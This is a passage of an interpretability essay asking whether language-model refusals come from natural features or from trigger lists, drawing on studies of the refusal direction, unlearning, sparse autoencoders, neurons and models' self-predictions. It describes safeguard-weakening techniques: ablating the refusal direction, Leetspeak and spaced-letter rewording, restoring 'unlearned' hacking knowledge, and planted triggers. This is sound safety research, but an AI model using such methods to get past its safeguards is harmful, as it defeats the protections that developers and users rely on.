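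Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

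The models suppressed their knowledge in two main ways. In some, cybersecurity text set off a change that disrupted later computation. In others, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be overtaken by another shortly before the output. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again, which supports the conclusion that the knowledge was still there.

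An informal 2024 research note, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, had reached a similar conclusion about one method, RMU. It found that RMU works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, and that clearing the junk with a simple intervention mostly restored the model's coherence.

Shone and Dunlap associate the backdoor-like mechanism with unlearning that generalises, and according to the news report, the methods that looked most successful on ordinary multiple-choice tests worked this way. That makes sense if the model already represents cybersecurity as a subject, because a disturbance tied to that representation will also affect questions that weren't in the training text. This complicates the lesson from near-copies, because broad generalisation on new questions was a good sign in the tests of Claude's character but here shows only that the trigger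 is broad. The model has learned a general feature, "this is about cybersecurity", but its developers wanted it to know less about hacking.

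## What makes a feature natural rather than a list under one name?

Anyone can turn a list into a single "feature" by naming it, as explained earlier, and names like "this is about cybersecurity" or "this request is harmful" can make the list sound like one property. The refusal direction may be only a named list too. Averaging activations over refused prompts produces a direction whatever those prompts have in common, so calling that direction a feature might only rename the prompts.

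Part of the trouble is that the word "feature" has two uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers apply it both to something inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and to the property of the input that this thing represents. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. Arditi and colleagues found a vehicle, but the naming objection is that it may have no content beyond "one of the prompts that this model refuses".

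In its simplest form, the objection makes a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Suppose that a model has ten unrelated detectors for ten kinds of harm, and that any one of them can cause a refusal. Their directions d₁ to d₁₀ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each harmful instruction activates one detector with strength a, and the instructions fall evenly into the ten kinds. The difference in means, scaled to length 1, is then

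r = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / √10,

which is a list in the form of a vector. Ablating r from an instruction of the first kind leaves

a d₁ − (a/10)(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀),

which still has nine-tenths of its original strength along d₁. The model would go on refusing nearly everything. In the real experiment, ablation cut Llama-3 8B's refusals from 95% to 1%, so the refusal direction is more than an average of separate detectors.

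A single refusal direction could still combine the outputs of separate detectors. If ten detectors all add to one later direction, averaging will find that direction and ablating it will stop the refusals, even though the prompts might have nothing in common except their effect on the model.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a more general version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald people have examined has been green, so they expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue". For some fixed time t, an object is grue if somebody observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Until t, every emerald people have examined is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two statements imply different colours for an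 emerald first observed after t.

Whether a property has a short description depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Green" seems simple, and "grue" seems like a list with two entries, because we start with "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", which means blue if somebody observes the object before t, and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would find "green" complicated, because it would mean grue for objects observed before t and bleen for all others.

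Goodman's own solution was entrenchment: "green" is the better word for new predictions because people have used it in many past ones and have hardly ever used "grue". Some philosophers find this unsatisfying, since human habits of speech don't seem to be a reason for emeralds to stay green. Entrenchment works better for language models, because the question is then about the model's own habits. Researchers can check whether a model already represented a property and whether it relies on that property elsewhere. The properties that are natural for a model might not be the ones with neat English names.

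Real experiments on refusal contain properties a little like grue. The instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to find their direction were all both "harmful" and "harmful and in ordinary spelling". More instructions of the same kind could never show which description fits the direction better, but Bin Safi's rewritten requests could. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction undid only 29% of refusals when the requests were in Leetspeak.

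### Yablo's pigeon

Goodman asked which properties people should extend to new cases, while Stephen Yablo asked how general a cause should be. *Proportionality* (2021), a post about James Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*, retells Yablo's best-known example. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to Yablo, the cause was that the target was red, not that it was scarlet, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. It would be too general to say the cause was that the target had a colour, because she ignores blue targets.

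In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo says that one possible cause, x, screens off another, y, if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. He calls a cause proportional to its effect when it screens off every more specific version of itself and no less specific version screens it off. Red meets both conditions. A red target that was not scarlet would still have attracted a peck, so red screens off scarlet. A coloured target that was not red would not have, so "coloured" does not screen off red.

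By the same reasoning, "asks about poisoning" is a better explanation than "asks about poisoning with arsenic" if the model would also refuse a question about poisoning with aconite. Yablo borrows another example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. Many different brain states would count as wanting to be on that roof. Quine called them a "gerrymandered range" with no manageable anatomical description, but they have the desire in common. Requests might likewise have harmfulness in common, even if they share no words.

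Other philosophers object to the rule. Shapiro and Sober imagine a quantity Y that depends on X and is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. "X = 3 caused Y = 6" breaks the rule, since X = 22 would have had the same effect, but it doesn't seem false. Bontly argues that proportionality is a feature of how people use language, not of causation itself. *Proportionality* describes a milder version, in which a causal claim can go wrong by being false or by leaving something out. "Sophie pecked because the target had a colour" is false, because it implies that she would peck at any colour. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" is an omission, and omissions come in degrees. By this standard, somebody who blames a refusal on the word "arsenic" may be correct but have left out most of the explanation.

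Proportionality does not always favour a natural property over a list. Suppose another pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and at triangles, with no single property behind both responses. When it pecks at a red triangle, the proportional cause is "red or triangular", which is a list with two entries. Yablo's rule can find the right level of generality, but we need Goodman's questions about new cases and earlier use to tell "red" from "red or triangular".

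### Four tests and the refusal direction

These ideas suggest four tests of whether a feature is natural. It should cover cases that researchers did not use to find it. The model should use it for purposes other than the behaviour being explained. The feature should have existed before training produced the behaviour, and changing the feature should change the behaviour.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a clear example of a natural feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes it as active for phrases such as "the coloured bridge in SF", for descriptions in other languages and for photographs. It is most active only when the bridge is in the input, so it does not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers amplified it and asked the model which food at McDonald's has the most calories,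 the model named the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models learn such features because recognising one thing under many descriptions helps them predict text.

The refusal direction has a more mixed record. The table compares it with the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found.

| Test | Refusal direction | Harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Covers new cases | mostly, but less well in altered spelling | yes, including many disguised requests |
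| Has other uses | little sign of any | yes, in judging whether a request could cause harm |
| Existed before refusal training | in part | in part |
| Changes refusal when researchers change it | yes | yes |

The refusal direction covers new cases better than any simple list of the 128 instructions it came from. In Gemma, it also covers many refusals that have nothing to do with safety, which we wouldn't expect if it represented harm.

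The refusal direction does worst on the test of other uses. After ablation, most models kept their scores on knowledge, science and arithmetic. This helps developers who want to edit one behaviour without damaging the rest, but it suggests that the models use the direction for little besides refusing. One possible exception is the "refuse and redirect" feature that spoiled Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiple-choice answers, although that feature belongs to a different model and may not correspond to the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction has a clearer second use, because it also affects how a model judges a request.

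The main evidence for earlier existence is that base models' activations on harmful instructions already pointed along the chat model's refusal direction. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a chat model is a modified base model. A direction that separates two sets of prompts in one will often separate them in the other, whatever it represents. Steering the finished model with a direction from pretraining is a harder test, and OLMo's directions did only modestly well on it.

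The refusal direction passes the intervention test more convincingly than it passes the others, but this test is easier to pass than it looks. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a model perform a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated one. If directions stood for concepts in a simple way, a longer vector would mean more of the same concept, and a sum of two vectors would mean both concepts at once. The four-task vector is a list of four behaviours in one direction, but an experimenter who tried only one strength would have taken it for a feature.

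The refusal direction is less open to this criticism, since it came from averaging activations and not from a search for any vector that works. Joad and colleagues also got more refusals, and not some other behaviour, at both strengths they used. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by step-by-step adjustment are more open to the criticism, because their search rewarded the effect itself.

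A wide enough search will also find features that pass a test by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many spots without allowing for chance. The paper cites similar results from interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If an autoencoder has 16,000 features and one useless feature in a thousand passes a test by accident, a search will return about 16 of them.

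They propose testing each explanation against a specific alternative. Studies of refusal have mostly used random directions, which are easy to outperform. A direction built from a list of triggers would be a harder test.

### How a tool can create or hide a list

A sparse autoencoder can make one property look like several. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, a feature often splits into narrower ones. A feature for words that begin with L might become two, one for capital L and one for lowercase. Similarly, a small autoencoder might return one feature for harmful requests, while a large one might return separate features for weapons, fraud and drugs. The model would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the number of features whether the model represents one kind of harm or many.

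Chanin and others (2024) described a related problem, absorption, that is harder to notice. They found a feature that seemed to represent words beginning with S but was inactive on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" represented the initial S instead.

This happens because of the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for the meaning of "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose that the activation contains s + t. An autoencoder can rebuild this from two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It can also use one feature with the direction (s + t)/√2 at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty. The "begins with S" feature then has an unexplained exception.

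A harm feature could acquire exceptions in this way too. Suppose that a "bomb" feature absorbed the harmfulness of requests about bombs. Someone who ablated the general harm feature would find that the model still refused those requests, and might conclude that it had a separate rule for bombs. The separate rule would exist only in the autoencoder. (Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers have already proposed fixes for splitting and absorption, and that the reliability of autoencoders is still in dispute.)

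Tools can also hide lists. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which contain no examples of what switches it off. Friedman and others (2025) instead tried describing features from the attention layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with a few types of rules about tokens. One type makes an output more likely when two things appear in order, so that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" favours "English". Another type cancels that effect, as when the city is "Montreal". A third depends on how many times a word has appeared.

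About a hundred rules of the first type were enough to describe most of the features well. But as early as layer 2, more than a quarter of the features also had cancelling rules, which a reader of the top examples would easily miss.

A feature can be natural even if the model computes it with a trigger list of a hundred rules about tokens. The model has to compute "Canadian city" from tokens somehow, and its first layers have little else to work with. A better test of naturalness is whether the feature responds to a small Canadian town that none of the rules mention.

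### Are neurons lists?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed to respond to lists of unrelated things. In 2020, Olah and others described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. That same year, Mu and Andreas described neurons with logical formulas, such as "(water or river) and not blue". For each neuron, they searched for the formula that best matched the parts of images where the neuron was active, measured by overlap. Longer formulas fitted better. Some of the "or"s joined related things, and others joined things with no obvious connection.

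The 2020 study by Olah and others also described a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, which became a standard example of superposition. Nick Cammarata, who helped find it, now thinks it was a mistake. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reported that nothing later in the network uses those dog neurons to detect cars. He attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's last layer to design problems. With ordinary improvements and the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

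According to Cammarata, most of the remaining neurons that look like arbitrary lists grew by small steps. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A formula for what it detects would need an "or". Nobody could have predicted "do it yourself" from "iy" alone, though someone who had seen the neuron respond to "diy" might well have. I think this neuron is somewhere between a list and a natural feature, because each entry extends the one before it but no property covers all three.

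Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small ones had a single neuron for cars, and larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Features therefore split in networks themselves, not just in autoencoders, which makes it harder to say how many features "car" is.

A 2023 OpenAI project rated about 1.7% of language model neurons interpretable, whereas Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

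In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. They grouped each neuron's strong responses by which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare second group for tornadoes.

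AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts. It was right 95% of the time. This is an easy test, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a crude description would do nearly as well as an exact one. The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is more persuasive because it tests the descriptions on new cases.

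The inputs that activate the "John" neuron studied by Shone and Dunlap look like a list, but its output does not. An automated description of when the neuron was active did not mention "John". The refusal direction may be similar, with a single output for a mixed set of inputs. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

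Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts while raising its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one of several replies, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear description, a list of 286,000 descriptions is not a short explanation of one token.

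Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Goodfire about neurons but expects the residual stream to be different, because it has a greater need to compress information. If that is right, readable neurons don't guarantee readable directions in the residual stream, which is where the refusal direction lies. Image models also provide some evidence against this view of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand than those from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's point about bad design may apply to it.

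In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire results but recalls that the field's original purpose was partly to anticipate bad behaviour in situations nobody had yet tried. Ordinary text is a poor sample of those situations, so a description that works well on it might still leave out a neuron's response to an unusual prompt that an auditor needs to know about.

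Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs or whole animals depending on their purpose, and don't treat any one level as the real one. On this view, a neuron, a direction and an autoencoder's feature could all be useful units. Tigges and colleagues partly agree, saying that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, which is close to Goodman's point about green and grue. Some descriptions still predict new cases better than others, though, so the choices aren't all equally good.

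### Arithmetic as the hard case

Nikankin and others (2024) looked for a general arithmetic procedure in Llama 3 8B and other models and found a collection of heuristics instead. Arithmetic seems a likely place to find a general rule, if models follow one anywhere, because schoolchildren learn a short procedure that works for every sum. In the models, individual neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers and made matching answers more likely. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an informal post about the result, gives the example of a neuron for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180.

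Rough patterns can add up to an exact answer. For 231 − 68, one neuron might add a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 158 to 167, and a third to every answer that ends in 3. Then 163 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. The answer depends on the overlap between these patterns, whereas any one entry in a trigger list is enough to produce the behaviour. The same few neurons can also combine to answer questions that weren't in the model's training data.

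Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate that narrows the sum to a range of ten is enough to settle on 95. Memorising every sum of two two-digit numbers would take 8,100 entries, whereas a table of last digits takes only 100. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

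The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" does well on the tests of naturalness. It covers any pair of numbers with those endings, and the model also used it outside plain sums, for example to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. So a model can do a task with a collection of heuristics that are each a natural feature.

Networks can also replace a list with a rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then after much more training suddenly does well on both. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, which would fit with the list being discarded. Nanda and others (2023) found that a small network trained on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112, used a single method based on trigonometry. But that network had only one task to learn. Nikankin and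 others found that in a language model, heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training, and they saw no later switch to one algorithm.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* extends this to everything neural networks do. It defines a heuristic as a simple local function, such as a lookup or an if-then rule, and proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways. A full account of one pass through a model might need between a thousand and a million heuristics. The post cites a network trained on the board game Othello, which seems to predict legal moves with a collection of such rules. It also acknowledges that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures, so the evidence is likely to be biased towards heuristics.

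Its bigger problem, which it also admits, is that enough heuristics can describe any computation. This reverses the naming objection, because a natural feature can be described as a list. The school method of addition, for example, consists of a hundred digit sums and a rule for carrying. But that short list works for numbers of any length, whereas neurons that recognise particular ranges don't help beyond the largest range they cover. One way to tell which kind of list a model has learned is to test it on sums with more digits than any in its training data.

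## When is each kind of explanation available, and how can they be compared?

Researchers can test a model on longer sums using only its answers, but to find a feature they usually need its activations and examples of prompts that do and don't produce the behaviour. Even with full access, they can find a feature only if the model represents some property that separates the two sets of prompts. A trigger list requires only prompts and replies, but it covers only what someone has tried. Even the crawler that found DeepSeek's forbidden topics could test only topics that had appeared in the model's output.

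The table shows what investigators can hope to find with each kind of access. Each row adds to the access in the row above. A general behaviour depends on one property, while a patchwork has several unrelated triggers. An arbitrary trigger is something such as a meaningless string that somebody planted.

| Access | General behaviour | Patchwork | Arbitrary trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | A property that predicts the behaviour, but no evidence that the model represents it | A list of the triggers tried so far | Nothing, unless somebody guesses the trigger |
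| Activations | A feature that ablation and steering can test | A list, with features for some entries | Signs of unusual training, but seldom the trigger |
| Training data | The examples that taught the behaviour | Entries that nobody would have guessed | The trigger, if a search finds it |

An investigator can learn a lot from a model's replies alone. Jordan collected 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that commercial models sometimes refused. When each was rewritten as a request for an explanation of the same topic, the model answered 263 of them on all four tries. About 29 would be expected if rewriting had made no difference. The feature "asks for something usable" can explain this result, whereas a list of topics cannot, because the topics stayed the same. Jordan did not test rewrites that still asked for something usable, so milder wording may account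 for some of the effect.

Searching the training data can save a lot of work analysing the model's internals. In one case, a simple search found the invented study behind a model's planted habits. But a search requires some idea of what to look for.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. For refusals, this would mean trying new prompts before training a sparse autoencoder.

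### Can the model explain itself?

Asking the model, or reading the reasons it gives, would be simpler still. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the replies that did not comply. In 70% of these, the model gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality. It gave no reason in 23%, cited its own rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to help in 1%.

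These figures are better evidence of how models write refusals than of why they refuse. All the prompts were harmful, so an ethical reason would have sounded right whatever caused the refusal. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical one in 92%. The causes of refusal could differ between these models, but a difference in writing style would be enough to explain the figures. Steering Gemma, as described earlier, could also make it give a plainly false reason.

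Predictions are easier to check than reasons. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent them the same requests in new conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

Accuracy was much lower, between 56% and 79%, on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each request came in three wordings, so a model would typically have refused one or two of the three. Someone who knew the more common outcome for each request could be right about 67% of the time by always predicting it. The best model did only moderately better than this.

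A model could also get a high overall score without any special knowledge of itself, by judging how harmful each request is, as an outsider would. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm and reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If the models answered everything below level 3 and refused everything at level 5, the rule "refuses levels 4 and 5" would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4's predictions about itself.

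In a harder task, Jordan had a model write requests that it would itself find hard to answer. Only 22.5% were usable, meaning that they drew at least one clear refusal in four tries. A generator that saw examples of what Claude Opus 5 had declined and answered reached 70%, and one that worked from a written specification reached 10%. Jordan concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly. But when the generator with examples had to cover more varied subjects, its rate fell to 22.8%, so the gap between 22.5% and 70% may have more to do with variety than with self-knowledge.

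Models are also unreliable when they state general rules. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their policy on each of 45 categories of harm and compared their answers with their behaviour. Average agreement ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for o4-mini, where 1 is perfect, but o4-mini gave no testable rule for 29% of the categories. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it then wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked.

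The lowest scores may exaggerate the problem. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may have pushed models to state firmer rules than they otherwise would. Most of the test prompts were altered versions of others, and some of these versions were in other languages. The first check for refusals searched for phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have counted some refusals in other languages as compliance.

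Training can improve self-explanation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied refusals that depend on the user's stated role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher. They recorded how Qwen3-8B responded with and without the role, then finetuned it to say how removing the role would change its response. Although the training penalised changes in the model's ordinary behaviour, some occurred, so they could check whether the model was describing its current behaviour or repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour. Where the two differed, its explanations favoured the current behaviour 63% of the time. On two tests of sycophancy, the figures were 79% and 82%.

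In one of the sycophancy tests, changes to the activations that affected the model's answer also tended to affect its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the explanation draws on some of the same computation as the answer. But the questioner has to name the role first, so a model trained in this way can help to check an entry on a trigger list only after somebody else has thought of it.

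### What makes one explanation better than another?

Whether an explanation comes from a researcher or from the model, the main test is whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. Two rates are needed to measure this:

hit rate = refusals it predicted / all refusals,

false alarm rate = answered prompts it predicted the model would refuse / all answered prompts.

Balanced accuracy combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate as ½(hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate), so guessing scores 0.5 even if most prompts get answers. Llama 3.1 405B's predictions of its own refusals show why both rates matter. It was right about 98.9% of the requests it nearly always refused, but only 68.7% of those it nearly always answered, because it predicted too many refusals.

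An explanation that is too broad produces false alarms, and one that is too narrow produces misses. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" in certain phrases. "The word *stop*" would be too broad, while "*stop* after *don't*" would be too narrow if the feature also responds to "can't stop".

An explanation's length matters because a list of every prompt a model has refused would score perfectly on those prompts. Interventions can also test both kinds of explanation, since removing the trigger or suppressing the feature should make refusal less likely.

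For a feature, testers also have to decide whether to base predictions on its measured strength or on its name, because these can lead to different predictions, as they did in the "B O M B" case.

### How do researchers score descriptions of features?

Most automated tests check how well a description predicts when a feature is active. In simulation, another model uses the description to estimate the feature's activity at each token, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and true activity. In detection, the model uses the description to predict which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

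Simulation scores were low at first. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Simulation also scores broad descriptions too highly. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a description covering every "stop" scored highly for a feature that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

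Writing new text from a description can expose this kind of error. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature had been labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it did not activate on text written to match that label. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, so the accurate explanation was a trigger list with one entry rather than a natural feature.

Some tests of feature descriptions can be passed without reading the descriptions. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Passages that did not activate a feature averaged 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for those that did. A rule that only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions had 0.838. That rule used information about how many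 marks the non-activating passages carried. Another rule based on the marks, without that information, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The descriptions do contain information. On passages without such clues, Chen found an average correlation of 0.331 between simulated and true activity when the simulator had the correct description, and 0.013 when it had another feature's description. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score possible without reading the description. The results show that a high score may be weak evidence of a good description, but they do not show that published rankings of methods are wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise attributes most of the variation in scores to choices about how to run the tests.

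An accurate description can also fit several features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Detection cannot reveal this, because a shared label may predict each feature that has it well. McCann proposes comparing a feature with its closest neighbours, using texts that activate one but not the other.

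Shared labels are not always a problem. Many of McCann's features come from different layers, and a model could carry one property through several layers. A researcher may not need to tell those features apart to predict the model's behaviour, but does need to in order to ablate one of them.

None of these tests shows what a feature does to the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore scores a description on the outputs that change when researchers stimulate the feature, as well as on the inputs that activate it. Tigges and colleagues tested whether a description could stand in for a neuron by replacing the neuron's strong activations with values that another model had predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. A description scores well on such a test if it correctly predicts the activity that affects the model's output.

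### The six poisons, scored

The six-poisons example can show how the choice of test prompts affects a comparison. The numbers are invented. Suppose the model refuses most questions about how to poison someone, and also tends to refuse harmless questions that name any of the six substances on the list.

The testers first use 200 familiar prompts:

- 60 ask how to poison someone with a listed substance, and the model refuses them all.
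- 20 are harmless questions about listed substances, such as arsenic in wallpaper, and the model refuses 16.
- 120 are about cooking and gardening, and the model answers them all.

They then use 200 prompts on new topics:

- 80 ask how to poison someone with substances that are not on the list, and the model refuses 72.
- 20 are harmless questions that mention listed substances in new settings, such as detective novels, and the model refuses 15.
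- 100 are about home repairs, and the model answers them all.

The list predicts a refusal whenever one of the six names appears, and the feature explanation predicts a refusal whenever somebody asks how to poison a person. For comparison, the table includes a rule that always predicts that the model will answer.

| | Always "answers" | Six names | "Asks about poisoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts: hits | 0 of 76 | 76 of 76 | 60 of 76 |
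| Familiar prompts: false alarms | 0 of 124 | 4 of 124 | 0 of 124 |
| Familiar prompts: correct | 62% | 98% | 92% |
| New topics: hits | 0 of 87 | 15 of 87 | 72 of 87 |
| New topics: false alarms | 0 of 113 | 5 of 113 | 8 of 113 |
| New topics: correct | 56.5% | 61.5% | 88.5% |

The list predicts better than the feature on familiar prompts because it accounts for the model's oversensitivity to the names. On new topics, the list misses every request about an unlisted poison and does only slightly better than always predicting that the model will answer. The feature's score drops by a few points on these topics, but it still predicts most of the refusals.

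A different choice of new prompts could have favoured the list. If most had been harmless questions about arsenic, the feature would have missed many refusals. The new prompts should therefore resemble the cases the explanation is meant to cover, and the testers should choose them before they know which explanation those prompts will favour.

### A feature with a list of exceptions

The two explanations make different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. The mixed form is:

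the behaviour occurs on x when f(x) > θ or E₁(x) or … or Eₖ(x),

where f is the feature and each E is an extra trigger. (Other exceptions could work the other way, by listing cases where the behaviour does not occur even though f is high.) In the example, the mixed explanation is "refuses if someone asks about poisoning or names one of the six substances". It gets 98% of the familiar prompts right, the same as the list, and 93.5% of the new ones, which is better than either explanation alone.

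The mixed explanation is also longer, so the comparison should take length into account. A simple way is to add the number of conditions in each explanation to the number of prompts it gets wrong, and prefer the explanation with the lower total. This treats each mistake as an exception that has to be noted separately.

| Explanation | Conditions | Total on familiar prompts | Total on all 400 prompts |
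|---|---|---|---|
| Six names | 6 | 10 | 87 |
| "Asks about poisoning" | 1 | 17 | 40 |
| Both together | 7 | 11 | 24 |

On the familiar prompts alone, the plain list scores one point better, because adding the feature makes the explanation longer without correcting any mistakes. On all 400 prompts, the mixed form scores much better. These totals depend on giving a condition and a mistake equal weight, which is arbitrary. An exception is worth adding if it corrects enough mistakes on prompts other than those used to write it. If testers add an exception after every surprising result, the explanation gradually becomes a list, and the feature explains less and less of the behaviour.

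Experts often already combine a general description of a feature with exceptions. In McCann's data, 70 features came with a note, and 39 of those notes included qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Tigges and colleagues' Colorado neuron, which in rare cases responds to tornadoes, is another example. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a reasonable explanation of refusals about bombs might be "refuses harmful requests, and also any question that spells *bomb* in separate letters". This explanation covers requests that nobody has tried, as well as refusals that the general description alone would miss.

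### What is each kind good for?

A trigger list is the better tool for finding an oversensitive word. A developer who learns that a model refuses harmless questions containing "kill" can train it on harmless examples of that word, and a user can choose another word. Neither would know what to change if they knew only that a refusal feature was active. A list is also the right explanation when the behaviour follows a list, as with OpenAI's stricter limits on what teenagers can ask about firearms.

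A feature is usually more useful than a list of triggers for predicting new cases, if it passes the tests of naturalness and works in similar settings. It can also help when the wording of a prompt is misleading, because investigators can measure the feature's strength without guessing how the model understood the prompt.

Neither kind of explanation can rule out further triggers. For a list, the reason is statistical. Suppose testers send a model n randomly chosen prompts and never see the behaviour. If it occurs on a share p of such prompts, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% only when p is greater than about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs on fewer than 0.03% of such prompts. The behaviour could still occur nearly 30,000 times a day in a service that receives 100 million such prompts daily.

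The calculation also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Someone who knows a planted trigger can use it whenever they like, even if it would never appear in a random sample.

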